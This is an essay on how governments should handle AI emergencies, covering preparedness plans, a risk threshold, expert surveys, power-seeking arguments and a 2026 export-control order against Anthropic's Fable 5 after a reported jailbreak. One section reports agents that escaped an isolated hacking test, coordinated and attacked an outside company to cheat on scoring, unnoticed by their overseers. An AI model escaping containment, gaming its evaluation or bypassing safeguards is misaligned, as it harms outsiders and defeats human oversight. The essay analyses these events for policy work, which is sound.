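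A vote on day 7 of an emergency is of little use if nobody knows whom to call when it starts. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) imagine a company whose new model speeds up AI research tenfold. Its safety staff fear that the model may soon be able to break out of the company's computers, and they could not tell if it were lying. Some employees want to warn the government but do not know which agency to contact.

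Wasil and colleagues propose that US officials regularly interview staff at frontier developers, run a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise an AI emergency, and place resident inspectors inside the companies, as in nuclear safety. A special unit would forecast dangerous capabilities and alert national security advisers. The government would also write down what should trigger each response plan, decide which agency is responsible for what, and hold drills. Most of these measures are ordinary administration and need no emergency powers.

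Governments also tend to prepare for the wrong crisis. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's register of national risks from 2008 to 2020, but planners did not allow for a disease like Covid-19, which people without symptoms could spread. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) recommends working out what a government must be able to do across many scenarios, instead of preparing only for the most likely one. If an unreleased model copied itself to rented cloud servers, for example, planners would ask who would notice, which agency would take charge, and what law would let it order a shutdown.

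In a small pilot covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and the concentration of power, the researchers rated 13 of the 65 government capabilities they had listed. They judged that governments could not use most of the 13 in time without preparation. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of them, with no substitutes, so one missing capability could make the response fail. The researchers did the rating themselves, at most twice for each capability, and say the numbers are only illustrative. Even so, it makes sense to ask about legal authority early, because a legislature can hardly write a good law during an attack.

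China has a more developed framework on paper. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that Chinese law divides emergency management into four phases, which are preventing and preparing for disasters, watching for early signs, responding, and rebuilding. Official guidelines of September 2025 apply these phases to generative AI and define four levels of severity. But China's existing AI rules mostly address harmful content and ordinary security failures, not catastrophes.

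Zhang and colleagues want China to make developers adopt *frontier safety policies*. In such a policy, a company says in advance which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what it will do if a model has them. For instance, it might commit to restricting any model that could help someone build a biological weapon. People who disagree about how soon such a model will arrive can still agree on what should happen if it does.

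Voluntary versions of these policies have proved fragile. Eight of the twenty companies that promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish one had not done so, according to Zhang and colleagues. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. It cited collective action problems, in which a company that stops alone may lose ground to others that carry on. Zhang and colleagues see this as a reason to put the commitments into law, where they would bind every developer.

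The Chinese system also shows that a government can plan for an emergency without limiting its emergency powers. It specifies what officials should do in each of the four phases, but China has no opposition party that could refuse to renew their powers.

### Ordinary risk management

Other writers would focus mainly on making AI emergencies rarer and less harmful. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells favour long-term planning and transparent standards over emergency measures. For example, a government worried about AI-designed viruses might tighten the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. This would help whichever AI model a terrorist used, and the government would not have to declare an emergency or name an enemy. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells concede that rivalry between the great powers makes long-term planning and transparent standards harder to achieve.

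The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a broader argument for it in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change society profoundly because organisations are slow to adopt a technology and rearrange their work around it. If AI spreads at a similar pace, existing institutions have time to adapt. They recommend *resilience*, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it, over drastic measures aimed at superintelligence. They particularly oppose restricting powerful AI to a few organisations, because a failure or break-in at one of them would then do much more damage.

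Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that AI will transform the economy suddenly. It is less reassuring about attacks, because a hospital may need years to approve a new AI system, while a criminal can use one the day it appears. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that defenders can also use AI to find and fix weaknesses first. That works for organisations with the staff to do it, but many hospitals don't have them.

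Resilience would make emergency powers less necessary and less harmful to use. If a hospital can work on paper for a few days, the president has less reason to withdraw a model. The withdrawal also does less harm to the hospital if its own systems run on that model.

### Whether advance powers invite use

Ackerman sums up the main objection to his own scheme as "If you build it, they will come". Once the law provides an AI emergency power, with a procedure and trained staff, officials may use it on moderate problems that ordinary law could handle. Without such a power, officials hesitate because they are unsure what is legal. Judges say in calm times that emergency measures are almost never lawful, tolerate some in a real crisis, and condemn them again afterwards. In *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, a response to Ackerman, Tribe and Gudridge (2004) distrust "talk of leaving the Constitution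 behind" whenever danger looms.

Ackerman replies that this cycle works only where serious emergencies come once or twice in a lifetime. If attacks come every few years, judges have no time to repair the damage in between, and each bad precedent supports the next. He also thinks good design can discourage overuse. In the Roman Republic, the consul who appointed a dictator could not choose himself, and no dictator could serve for more than six months. Rome appointed about ninety dictators in three centuries, and none broke the time limit. But that rate of one every three or four years also partly supports the objection, although some dictators had only ceremonial duties.

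Even without a law on AI emergencies, officials would have emergency powers. Governors have broad disaster statutes, and the National Emergencies Act lets a president renew an emergency every year just by publishing a notice and informing Congress. A carefully limited AI law would not help much if it were only added to these older powers, because officials could use whichever had the fewest conditions. Ackerman expects the courts to stop presidents from bypassing the kind of statute he proposes. Congress could make that more likely by stating in the law that its procedure is the only one for AI emergencies.

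## How much evidence should justify an exceptional measure

A law on AI emergencies has to say how sure officials must be of a danger before they invoke the law. Ackerman would wait for an actual attack, and Frazier would wait for findings that outsiders can check. Bostrom thinks governments may have to prepare before anyone can see the danger clearly. They disagree partly about how likely a catastrophe is and how much harm a mistaken measure would do.

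### A threshold for acting

On this test, a government should take an exceptional measure if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C* + *a* × *A*

One test for an exceptional measure is whether the loss it can be expected to prevent is greater than the loss it can be expected to cause, or *prL* > *C* + *aA*. Here *p* is the probability of the threat, *r* is the share of the risk that the measure removes, and *L* is the loss if the threat comes true. *C* is the loss the measure causes directly, *a* is the added chance that officials abuse the power or make it permanent, and *A* is the loss if they do.

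Suppose a measure does 1 unit of harm and removes a tenth of the risk. The units are arbitrary because only the relative amounts matter. The table shows how likely the threat must be before the measure is worth taking.

| Assumption | *L* | *a* | *A* | Threshold for *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody abuses the power | 1,000 | 0 | – | 1% |
| Officials may abuse it | 1,000 | 0.02 | 200 | 5% |
| The threat is existential | 100,000 | 0.02 | 200 | 0.05% |
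| Permanent tyranny is existential too | 100,000 | 0.02 | 100,000 | about 20% |

Calling the threat existential cuts the threshold from 5 percent to 0.05 percent without any new evidence that the threat is real. But a permanent tyranny also meets the definition of an existential risk. Anyone who counts extinction as a very large harm must count such a tyranny the same way when weighing the danger of the remedy, and this raises the threshold four hundredfold.

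When both losses are equally vast, their size almost cancels out, and the measure is justified only if it removes more risk than it adds. The result therefore depends as much on the measure as on the threat. If a sunset clause and judicial review cut the chance of abuse from 2 percent to 0.5 percent, the threshold in the last row falls to about 5 percent. If the chance of abuse stays at 2 percent and the measure removes only a hundredth of the risk, it is not justified even when the catastrophe is certain. Most measures carry much less danger of permanent tyranny than a worldwide surveillance authority would, so the last row does not apply to, say, a week-long shutdown of one data centre.

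The value of *r* should count only what the measure adds to ordinary law. In the second row, the measure removes 10 percent of the risk. If a statute passed six months later would remove 8 percent, acting outside normal rules gains only two percentage points, and the threshold rises from 5 to 25 percent if the measure's extra costs are unchanged. An advocate who says that legislation is too slow is claiming, in effect, that this difference is large.

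*C* can also be much larger than the cost of enforcement, because a worldwide halt would give up some of the faster growth that AI might bring, along with any medicines that came with it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) examines how high a probability of catastrophe a benevolent planner would tolerate in return for that growth. Raising *C* from 1 to 50 in the second row raises the threshold to 54 percent.

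Speakers also need evidence for *L*. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the collapse of civilisation does not imply extinction, because people live far apart and some depend little on modern infrastructure. A process that wrecked global institutions would cause extinction only if something also killed the survivors. Showing that AI could bring down power grids therefore does not justify the figure of 100,000 unless the speaker also shows that the collapse would be permanent.

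### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

If *L* can grow without limit, the test can justify any measure. An advocate who counts everybody who might ever live could set *L* at a million billion. With the other values from the third row, the threshold would then fall to one in 20 trillion, and the test would allow a minister to suspend the constitution over a threat that nobody could distinguish from an invented one.

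Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, a name Yudkowsky coined. A stranger with no weapon asks for your wallet and promises you a huge reward tomorrow. However little you believe him, he can name a reward so large that handing over the wallet has a higher expected value than keeping it.

People who worry about AI usually respond to the objection known as Pascal's mugging, that a tiny chance of an enormous harm could justify almost anything, by saying that their probabilities are not tiny. Homeowners insure against fires that are far less likely than 10 percent, and most people consider this reasonable. This is a good response if the 10 percent estimate has some basis and the proposed measure would significantly reduce the risk.

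Another reply is that acting and not acting can both risk vast losses. Halting AI development might prevent extinction by AI, but it might also delay a defence against an engineered pandemic. If both losses would be enormous, the decision depends on ordinary evidence about which is more likely.

A government could also ignore every probability below some cut-off, such as one in 10,000. It could then dismiss Pascal's mugger, who makes an extravagant threat that is almost certainly false. But if it ignored a thousand independent dangers just under the cut-off, the chance that at least one would occur is about 9.5 percent. Lawyers could also get a danger under the cut-off by splitting it into several less likely ones.

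For someone drafting a law, the most useful reply is that larger claims need more evidence. A stranger becomes less believable when he promises a thousand times as much, and the probability that AI kills everyone differs from the probability that it disables some hospitals. Officials should therefore have to show evidence for the particular loss they name. A judge can enforce that requirement without deciding how much the distant future is worth.

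### What experts estimate

The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, which has polled AI researchers since 2016. In 2023 it surveyed 2,778 of them and asked 1,321 for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the median answer as 5 percent and the mean as 16.2 percent. Answers ranged from 0 to 100 percent.

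AI Impacts collected answers for its next survey in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, reports that the survey had 1,580 respondents, with a median risk estimate of 10 percent and a mean of 18.3 percent. Across 1,489 answers to three versions of the question, 51 percent of researchers put the risk at 10 percent or more and 26 percent put it at 25 percent or more. With the table's invented numbers, the median researcher would approve the measure in the second row and reject the one in the last, while at least a quarter of researchers would approve both.

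About nine in ten of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited did not reply. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused because he thought many of the questions took the existential view for granted, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. AI Impacts says in its *FAQ* that it assigned different wordings at random, and that in 2023 each produced a median of 5 or 10 percent. This shows that the answers don't depend much on the wording, but it doesn't show that the people who answered are typical. Self-selection can matter a great deal. For example, the audience at a Harvard event on the subject gave a mean of 50.5 percent before the event began. On the other hand, the survey probably under-represents staff at frontier developers, who now publish less in the journals and conferences from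 which AI Impacts drew its list.

Professional forecasters tend to give lower numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 that asked for the probability of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert puts the chance of this at 0.08 percent by 2030 and 2 percent by 2100 if AI progresses slowly, and at 1 percent and 10 percent if it progresses rapidly. The report's summary gives these medians but no sample size.

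Higher probability estimates often refer to smaller disasters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in three anonymous rounds in late 2025, letting them read each other's reasons and revise their answers. With no new safeguards, the experts gave dangerous AI capabilities a 21.5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. A loss of more than $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, and Hurricane Katrina cost more than that. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* adds that many risk frameworks call a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable", a level that would normally trigger mandatory precautions. That supports regulation, which governments can introduce by normal procedure. The same experts also gave the centralisation of power by AI more than a 10 percent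 chance of causing a catastrophe, even with practical safeguards. Anyone who cites the survey to justify an exceptional measure should also cite this estimate, because such measures can centralise power too.

Individual estimates vary even more. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the risk at 99 percent and Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, at effectively zero, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, estimates the chance of extinction within a decade at above 10 percent, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

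AI systems agree with each other much more. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question. The median answer was 10 percent, and nine in ten models answered between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. But the models learned from much of the same writing, so their answers are not 241 independent opinions.

Researchers disagree about timing as well. In the AI Impacts survey, the median forecast gave machines an even chance of doing every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2042, and an even chance of automating every *occupation* by 2098. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers, and 22 percent said that artificial general intelligence already existed, while 52 percent said it needed a fundamental breakthrough, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui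 mai mare risc al AI*. Depending on which of these views is right, a legislature has decades to prepare or perhaps no time.

An emergency power requires evidence of risk over the next weeks or months, which none of these surveys quite measures. An order against one company, such as the June 2026 export-control order against Anthropic, also requires evidence about that company's model, which an average estimate of the risk from AI cannot provide.

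### Whether AI systems would seek power

AI has never caused human extinction, so estimates of the risk depend heavily on arguments rather than past cases. One of the main arguments is that AI systems with widely differing goals would seek power, because power helps with almost any goal, and would end up disempowering humanity. The claim that such systems would pursue the same means is called *instrumental convergence*.

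In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the leading defences of instrumental convergence don't support predictions of catastrophe. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Predicting a catastrophe requires showing that an AI system would pursue power even if this permanently disempowered humanity, not just that power would be useful to it.

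Advocates often reply that developers cannot specify goals exactly. In one experiment, an agent rewarded for having few visibly dry tomatoes put a bucket over its head. Thorstad accepts that such mistakes happen but doubts that they would grow into catastrophic ones, since language models understand instructions far better than that simple agent did. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused for sensible moral reasons.

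Other defences are mathematical. For example, an agent might end up in any of four states, one of which is shutdown. If the rewards are shuffled among those states, the best one falls outside shutdown in three cases out of four. Theorems of this kind show that keeping more options open is better for most ways of assigning rewards.

Thorstad replies by adding "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave once it enters. Most shuffles then favour Dreamland. If agents behaved as the shuffles suggest, developers could make them safe by giving them access to Dreamland. If agents did not behave that way, we can learn little from the shuffles about whether they would resist shutdown. Training does not assign values at random, and he thinks a reasonably well-trained agent is unlikely to end up with monstrous values merely because there are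 more of them than decent ones.

The Dreamland argument is a strong objection to drawing conclusions from the theorems alone. The conversation with GPT-4o is much weaker evidence, because a model can give the right answer in a chat and act differently during a long task. Thorstad does not claim to have shown that AI is safe. His criticism should lower *p* for someone who relied mainly on the power-seeking argument, but it does not change the risk from terrorists or governments using AI.

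### The agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated hacking test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, providing some evidence about how agents behave on long tasks. The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored and cheat on it, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. The OpenAI researchers running the test did not know about the attack while it was happening, and other developers soon disclosed similar incidents, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article.

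These incidents are a good reason to treat containment as urgent. Agents crossed boundaries their developers had set, worked together on a large scale and harmed outsiders before anybody stopped them. The incidents also give less reason to hope that a model that answers decently in conversation will behave decently when carrying out tasks.

The incidents during the AI agents' hacking test should raise an estimate of existential risk somewhat, and an estimate of the risk of smaller disasters by more. The agents were trying to get a better score, and nothing in the investigators' findings suggests that they were seeking lasting control over people. Because they were being tested on hacking, they also had the skills and the encouragement to break into things. Incidents like these would be likely if AI were on course for catastrophe, but also fairly likely if developers had merely run careless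 tests.

*Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the safety researcher Paul Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Even if he is right, that does not show that normal rules have failed. The investigation found gaps in OpenAI's testing procedures, and an ordinary statute could require better isolation, constant monitoring and prompt reporting. The case for an emergency power is strongest for the hours after an escape, when someone may need to order a shutdown.

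### The gap between American and Chinese models

The race argument has to pass the same test. Its *p* is the probability that China would build superintelligence first, turn it into a military monopoly and use it to dominate everyone permanently. If China had a 30 percent chance of building superintelligence first, a 20 percent chance of then gaining a monopoly and a 50 percent chance of using it that way, *p* would be 3 percent. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why evidence that China is catching up is not by itself evidence of a threat to national survival.

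Two measurements give a rough idea of the gap between American and Chinese models. Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2025 used a public ranking in which people compare the answers of two anonymous chatbots. On that ranking, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from about 9 percent in January 2024 to under 2 percent in February 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined many benchmarks and estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023. Both results can be right, because a difference that users hardly notice in everyday conversation may still be large on hard problems. Both are older than Anthropic's Mythos, and the gap may have changed since.

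China's seven-month lag is much shorter than the "many years" by which Bessent thinks it trails in making advanced chips. It is also too short for Aschenbrenner's plan, since a six-month pause for safety would use up nearly all of it. But the lag is not evidence that China is about to leap ahead. The figures leave out models that companies keep for internal use, and they do not measure military strength. Even with public benchmarks, officials could still overestimate a secret Chinese project, as their predecessors overestimated Soviet missile forces during the "missile gap".

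Speeding up American AI also adds the danger of losing control of AI, which belongs on the right-hand side of the test. Suppose a crash programme cuts the 3 percent risk from China to 2 percent. It fails the test if it raises the risk of an equally bad loss of control by more than one percentage point. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 eight points higher with rapid progress than with slow progress. A catastrophe by their definition is less severe than extinction, and one national programme would not account for the whole difference, but an eighth of the difference would be enough to cancel the gain.

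### Who could certify a threat

Neither the developer of a model nor an official seeking an exceptional power should be the only judge of the threat. Government AI safety institutes have the technical staff to assess it, but they answer to the ministers who would use the power. METR and Redwood are independent of both developers and governments, but they investigated the July attack at OpenAI's invitation. A developer with more to hide might not invite outside investigators.

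*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one group write detailed scenarios of disasters that have never happened, while insurance underwriters separately estimate how likely and how costly each would be. Decision-makers would then combine the results. The US terrorism insurance programme already does part of this. It has asked insurers what they would lose if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium across Atlanta on a particular Tuesday morning.

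Keeping the two groups apart is sensible, because people who have worked out a story in detail tend to overestimate its likelihood. Underwriters also lose money when they misprice a risk. This gives them a reason to be accurate about an attack on a power grid but not about extinction, since no insurer would be left to pay the claim. Carpenter and colleagues also stress that with AI, analysts may not be able to list what could go wrong, so a certificate that no known threat exists would not mean much.

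For AI, a statute could create a body with the right to test any frontier model, and fund it through a levy that no single developer could withdraw. Government and opposition parties could each appoint some of its members. The body would publish its estimates of *p* and *r*, including dissents, and leave *L* and *A* to elected politicians, because engineers have no special authority on whether tyranny is as bad as extinction. Its members might be tempted to exaggerate threats to seem important. One remedy is to require forecasts that come due within a year, so that others can check the body's record.

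The same body could test Chinese models that anyone can download. For secret projects it would have to rely on intelligence, which the executive controls, so Ackerman's opposition-led committees would be a useful check.

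## The June 2026 export-control order against Anthropic

In June 2026 the US government took a frontier model off the market with a confidential letter to its developer, Anthropic. No independent body had certified the threat, and Congress had not voted. According to National Law Review, this was the first known case of the United States using export controls against a particular frontier model.

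### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on Tuesday, June 9. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards meant to prevent its use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and almost any human expert, so Fable's safeguards mattered a great deal.

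On Thursday evening Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way of bypassing those safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but giving no further details.

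The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, barred Anthropic from giving either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, as News Times (2026) reported from a copy seen by Bloomberg. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone worldwide, including the American citizens whom the order left free to use both models. Fable was unavailable by about 10 p.m.

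### Two accounts of the threat

David Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, gave the fullest public version of the government's case the next day. He said his account was based on conversations inside and outside government. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had found a way past the barrier between Fable and the hacking abilities of Mythos. In his account, the administration asked Dario Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and he refused. The administration then issued the order "reluctantly" and wanted to lift it as soon as Anthropic had fixed the bypass. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious almost by definition, and added that Anthropic had itself lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a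 cyberweapon. He denied that the order was linked to the company's earlier disputes with the administration.

Other officials blamed the company's attitude. One told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in addressing vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated.

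Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the order before a House committee in July. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether BIS had done that evaluation, he said the job belonged to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the department that tests frontier models.

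On June 12, Anthropic described a much smaller problem. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which had revealed a few minor, already known software flaws, and that other public models could find the same flaws without any bypass. The company said it had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others, and that nobody had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. It argued that if every narrow bypass justified a recall, no developer could release a new model.

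Anthropic's next account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), is more detailed and slightly less reassuring. It discloses that in one case Fable had also produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. But every model Anthropic tested, including several weaker ones, could do the same. It also reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

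The two sides disagree more about how to describe the events of June 12 than about the events themselves. Anthropic did not take Fable down before the letter arrived, and Sacks calls this a refusal. The company could hardly have built and tested a fix in 90 minutes, but it could have paused access, as it did that night. Anthropic objects that the government wanted it to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people without showing why.

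Anthropic has published more evidence on how dangerous the bypass was. Outsiders could in principle repeat its comparison with other models, whereas Kessler described no test results to the committee. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions (Freifeld, 2026, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). But Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and it had a strong reason to play down the problem because it had just filed confidentially to go public. Amazon had invested billions in Anthropic and stood to lose from the alarm it raised, so its warning was probably sincere, though it may still have been wrong.

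Anthropic's comparison shows that the bypass gave Amazon's researchers nothing they could not have got from a weaker model, but it does not show what a more determined attacker might have got by developing the method further. If such an attacker would have got nothing more, withdrawing Fable removed almost none of the risk, because the weaker models stayed on sale. But the government had a reasonable case for a short pause if the method could have been a first step towards the full abilities of Mythos.

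The White House may also have issued the order because it suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, according to a Semafor report cited by Tom's Hardware. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak, and that the company blocks access to its products from inside China.

### "Is informed" letters and deemed exports

The order depended on four legal steps:

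1. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of civilian technology that also has military uses. BIS applies the law through a long set of rules, the Export Administration Regulations.
2. BIS usually publishes lists of the items, buyers and countries that need a licence. But it can also send an *"is informed" letter*, which imposes a licence requirement on one company at once, without public rulemaking.
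3. Lutnick cited a regulation on exports for military intelligence (15 C.F.R. § 744.22) and a section of the act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security (50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1)).
4. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's home country. If a Canadian engineer in Seattle reads a controlled design, the law treats this as sending the design to Canada.

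Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to makers of chips and chip equipment, usually about particular customers in China, and often follows them with a public rule. But it calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented, because the order covered every foreigner in the world.

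That breadth fits poorly with the first provision Lutnick cited, which deals with military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick warned of an "unacceptable risk" that such users would get the models, as Freifeld reported, but he did not explain what they would do with them. His best defence is that if Anthropic could not tell a Russian intelligence officer from a Canadian programmer online, only a ban on all foreigners would reliably stop the officer. But by that reasoning, the government could use a rule about a few countries' spies to control almost any online service.

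### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

The main legal question is whether a foreigner who types a question into Fable and reads the answer has received any controlled technology. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considered this three days after the order. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal framework "facially plausible", but how plausible depended on what exactly the government wanted to control:

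- **The weights**, the billions of numbers that make up a model, are the easiest to fit under export law, because anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy. But they stay on Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would affect only foreign employees who work with them directly.
- **The outputs** might count as technology too. The regulations cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some of those items are tools for cyberattacks.
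- **Access** to the running model is the most doubtful. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over the internet. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not go that far.

Bloomberg published the letter the day after Rozenshtein wrote, so Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* could examine its wording. The essay finds that Lutnick put the licence requirement on the models themselves and did not mention particular outputs. This weakens the argument about outputs and leaves the government relying mainly on the one about access.

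The essay casts doubt on whether access to a model counts as receiving its technology. BIS explained in 2016 that someone with only potential access to a technology has not received it, because such access does not reveal how the technology works. The bureau has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. A Fable user sees answers but not the weights, design or source code.

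Commerce could reply that users can extract a model's abilities without seeing its weights. In *distillation*, a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this. The essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes work backwards from a finished program to its source code, but giving a foreigner the finished program is not a deemed export. The comparison is good but imperfect, since distillation may be easier than reconstructing source code and may give a rival more of what it wants.

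The essay also suggests that Anthropic might have used an exemption for software that is already widely disseminated. But the company's best argument is that users never receive the model when they ask it questions, which makes it hard to say that Anthropic has disseminated it to them.

Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay agree that the law probably covers model weights and that its coverage of remote use is doubtful. They differ mainly in emphasis, because Rozenshtein considers whether the government had any arguable basis, while the essay considers whether the letter as written would survive a challenge. A court could have accepted a narrow order about weights while striking down the ban on foreign users.

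A clearer legal basis for controlling weights had briefly existed. In January 2025 the Biden administration put the weights of advanced models on the public control list, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and formally removed the listing in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The administration kept the power to issue export-control letters about individual models.

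### Lifting the order

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the order. On June 26 Lutnick wrote that the talks had brought "significant progress", and that a licence was no longer needed to share Mythos 5 with a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that his department had assessed the risk of diversion and that he found the safeguards appropriate. The model with fewer safeguards therefore returned first, to a few trusted users, while the public version remained unavailable.

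Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable returned on July 1. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers for signs of misuse. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but also flags harmless requests from programmers more often.

In return, Anthropic committed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the exact terms have not been made public. In its own announcement, Anthropic also promised designated agencies early access to its most advanced models and a "significant" amount of computing power for government research.

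Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or "should circumstances change", a condition that almost anything could meet. He announced publicly that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Four weeks earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to share models with the government up to 30 days before release. The order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing or preclearance.

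### Congress and the courts

Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions on June 18 in a letter, Office of Congressman Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what evidence showed a risk of military-intelligence use, whether other available models had the same abilities, and who would decide when to restore access. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the act requires when the government identifies an emerging technology to control, and if not, what allowed Commerce to skip it.

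They wanted a reply by June 26. Even if Commerce sent one, the matter was still unsettled in August, when a group of senators asked the administration for the "public process and standards" it uses to decide when a model is dangerous enough to restrict. The Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) gave the administration 30 days to answer.

Kessler partly answered the question about process at a July 14 hearing on his bureau's budget, where he said the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but an "is informed" letter does not require their formal approval. The government can therefore impose a licence requirement more easily than it can grant a licence.

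*Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026) reports that he also described the order as a step towards objective standards for the whole government. But when a Democrat asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate with a voluntary scheme, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that private letters to single companies were replacing open rules that apply to everyone.

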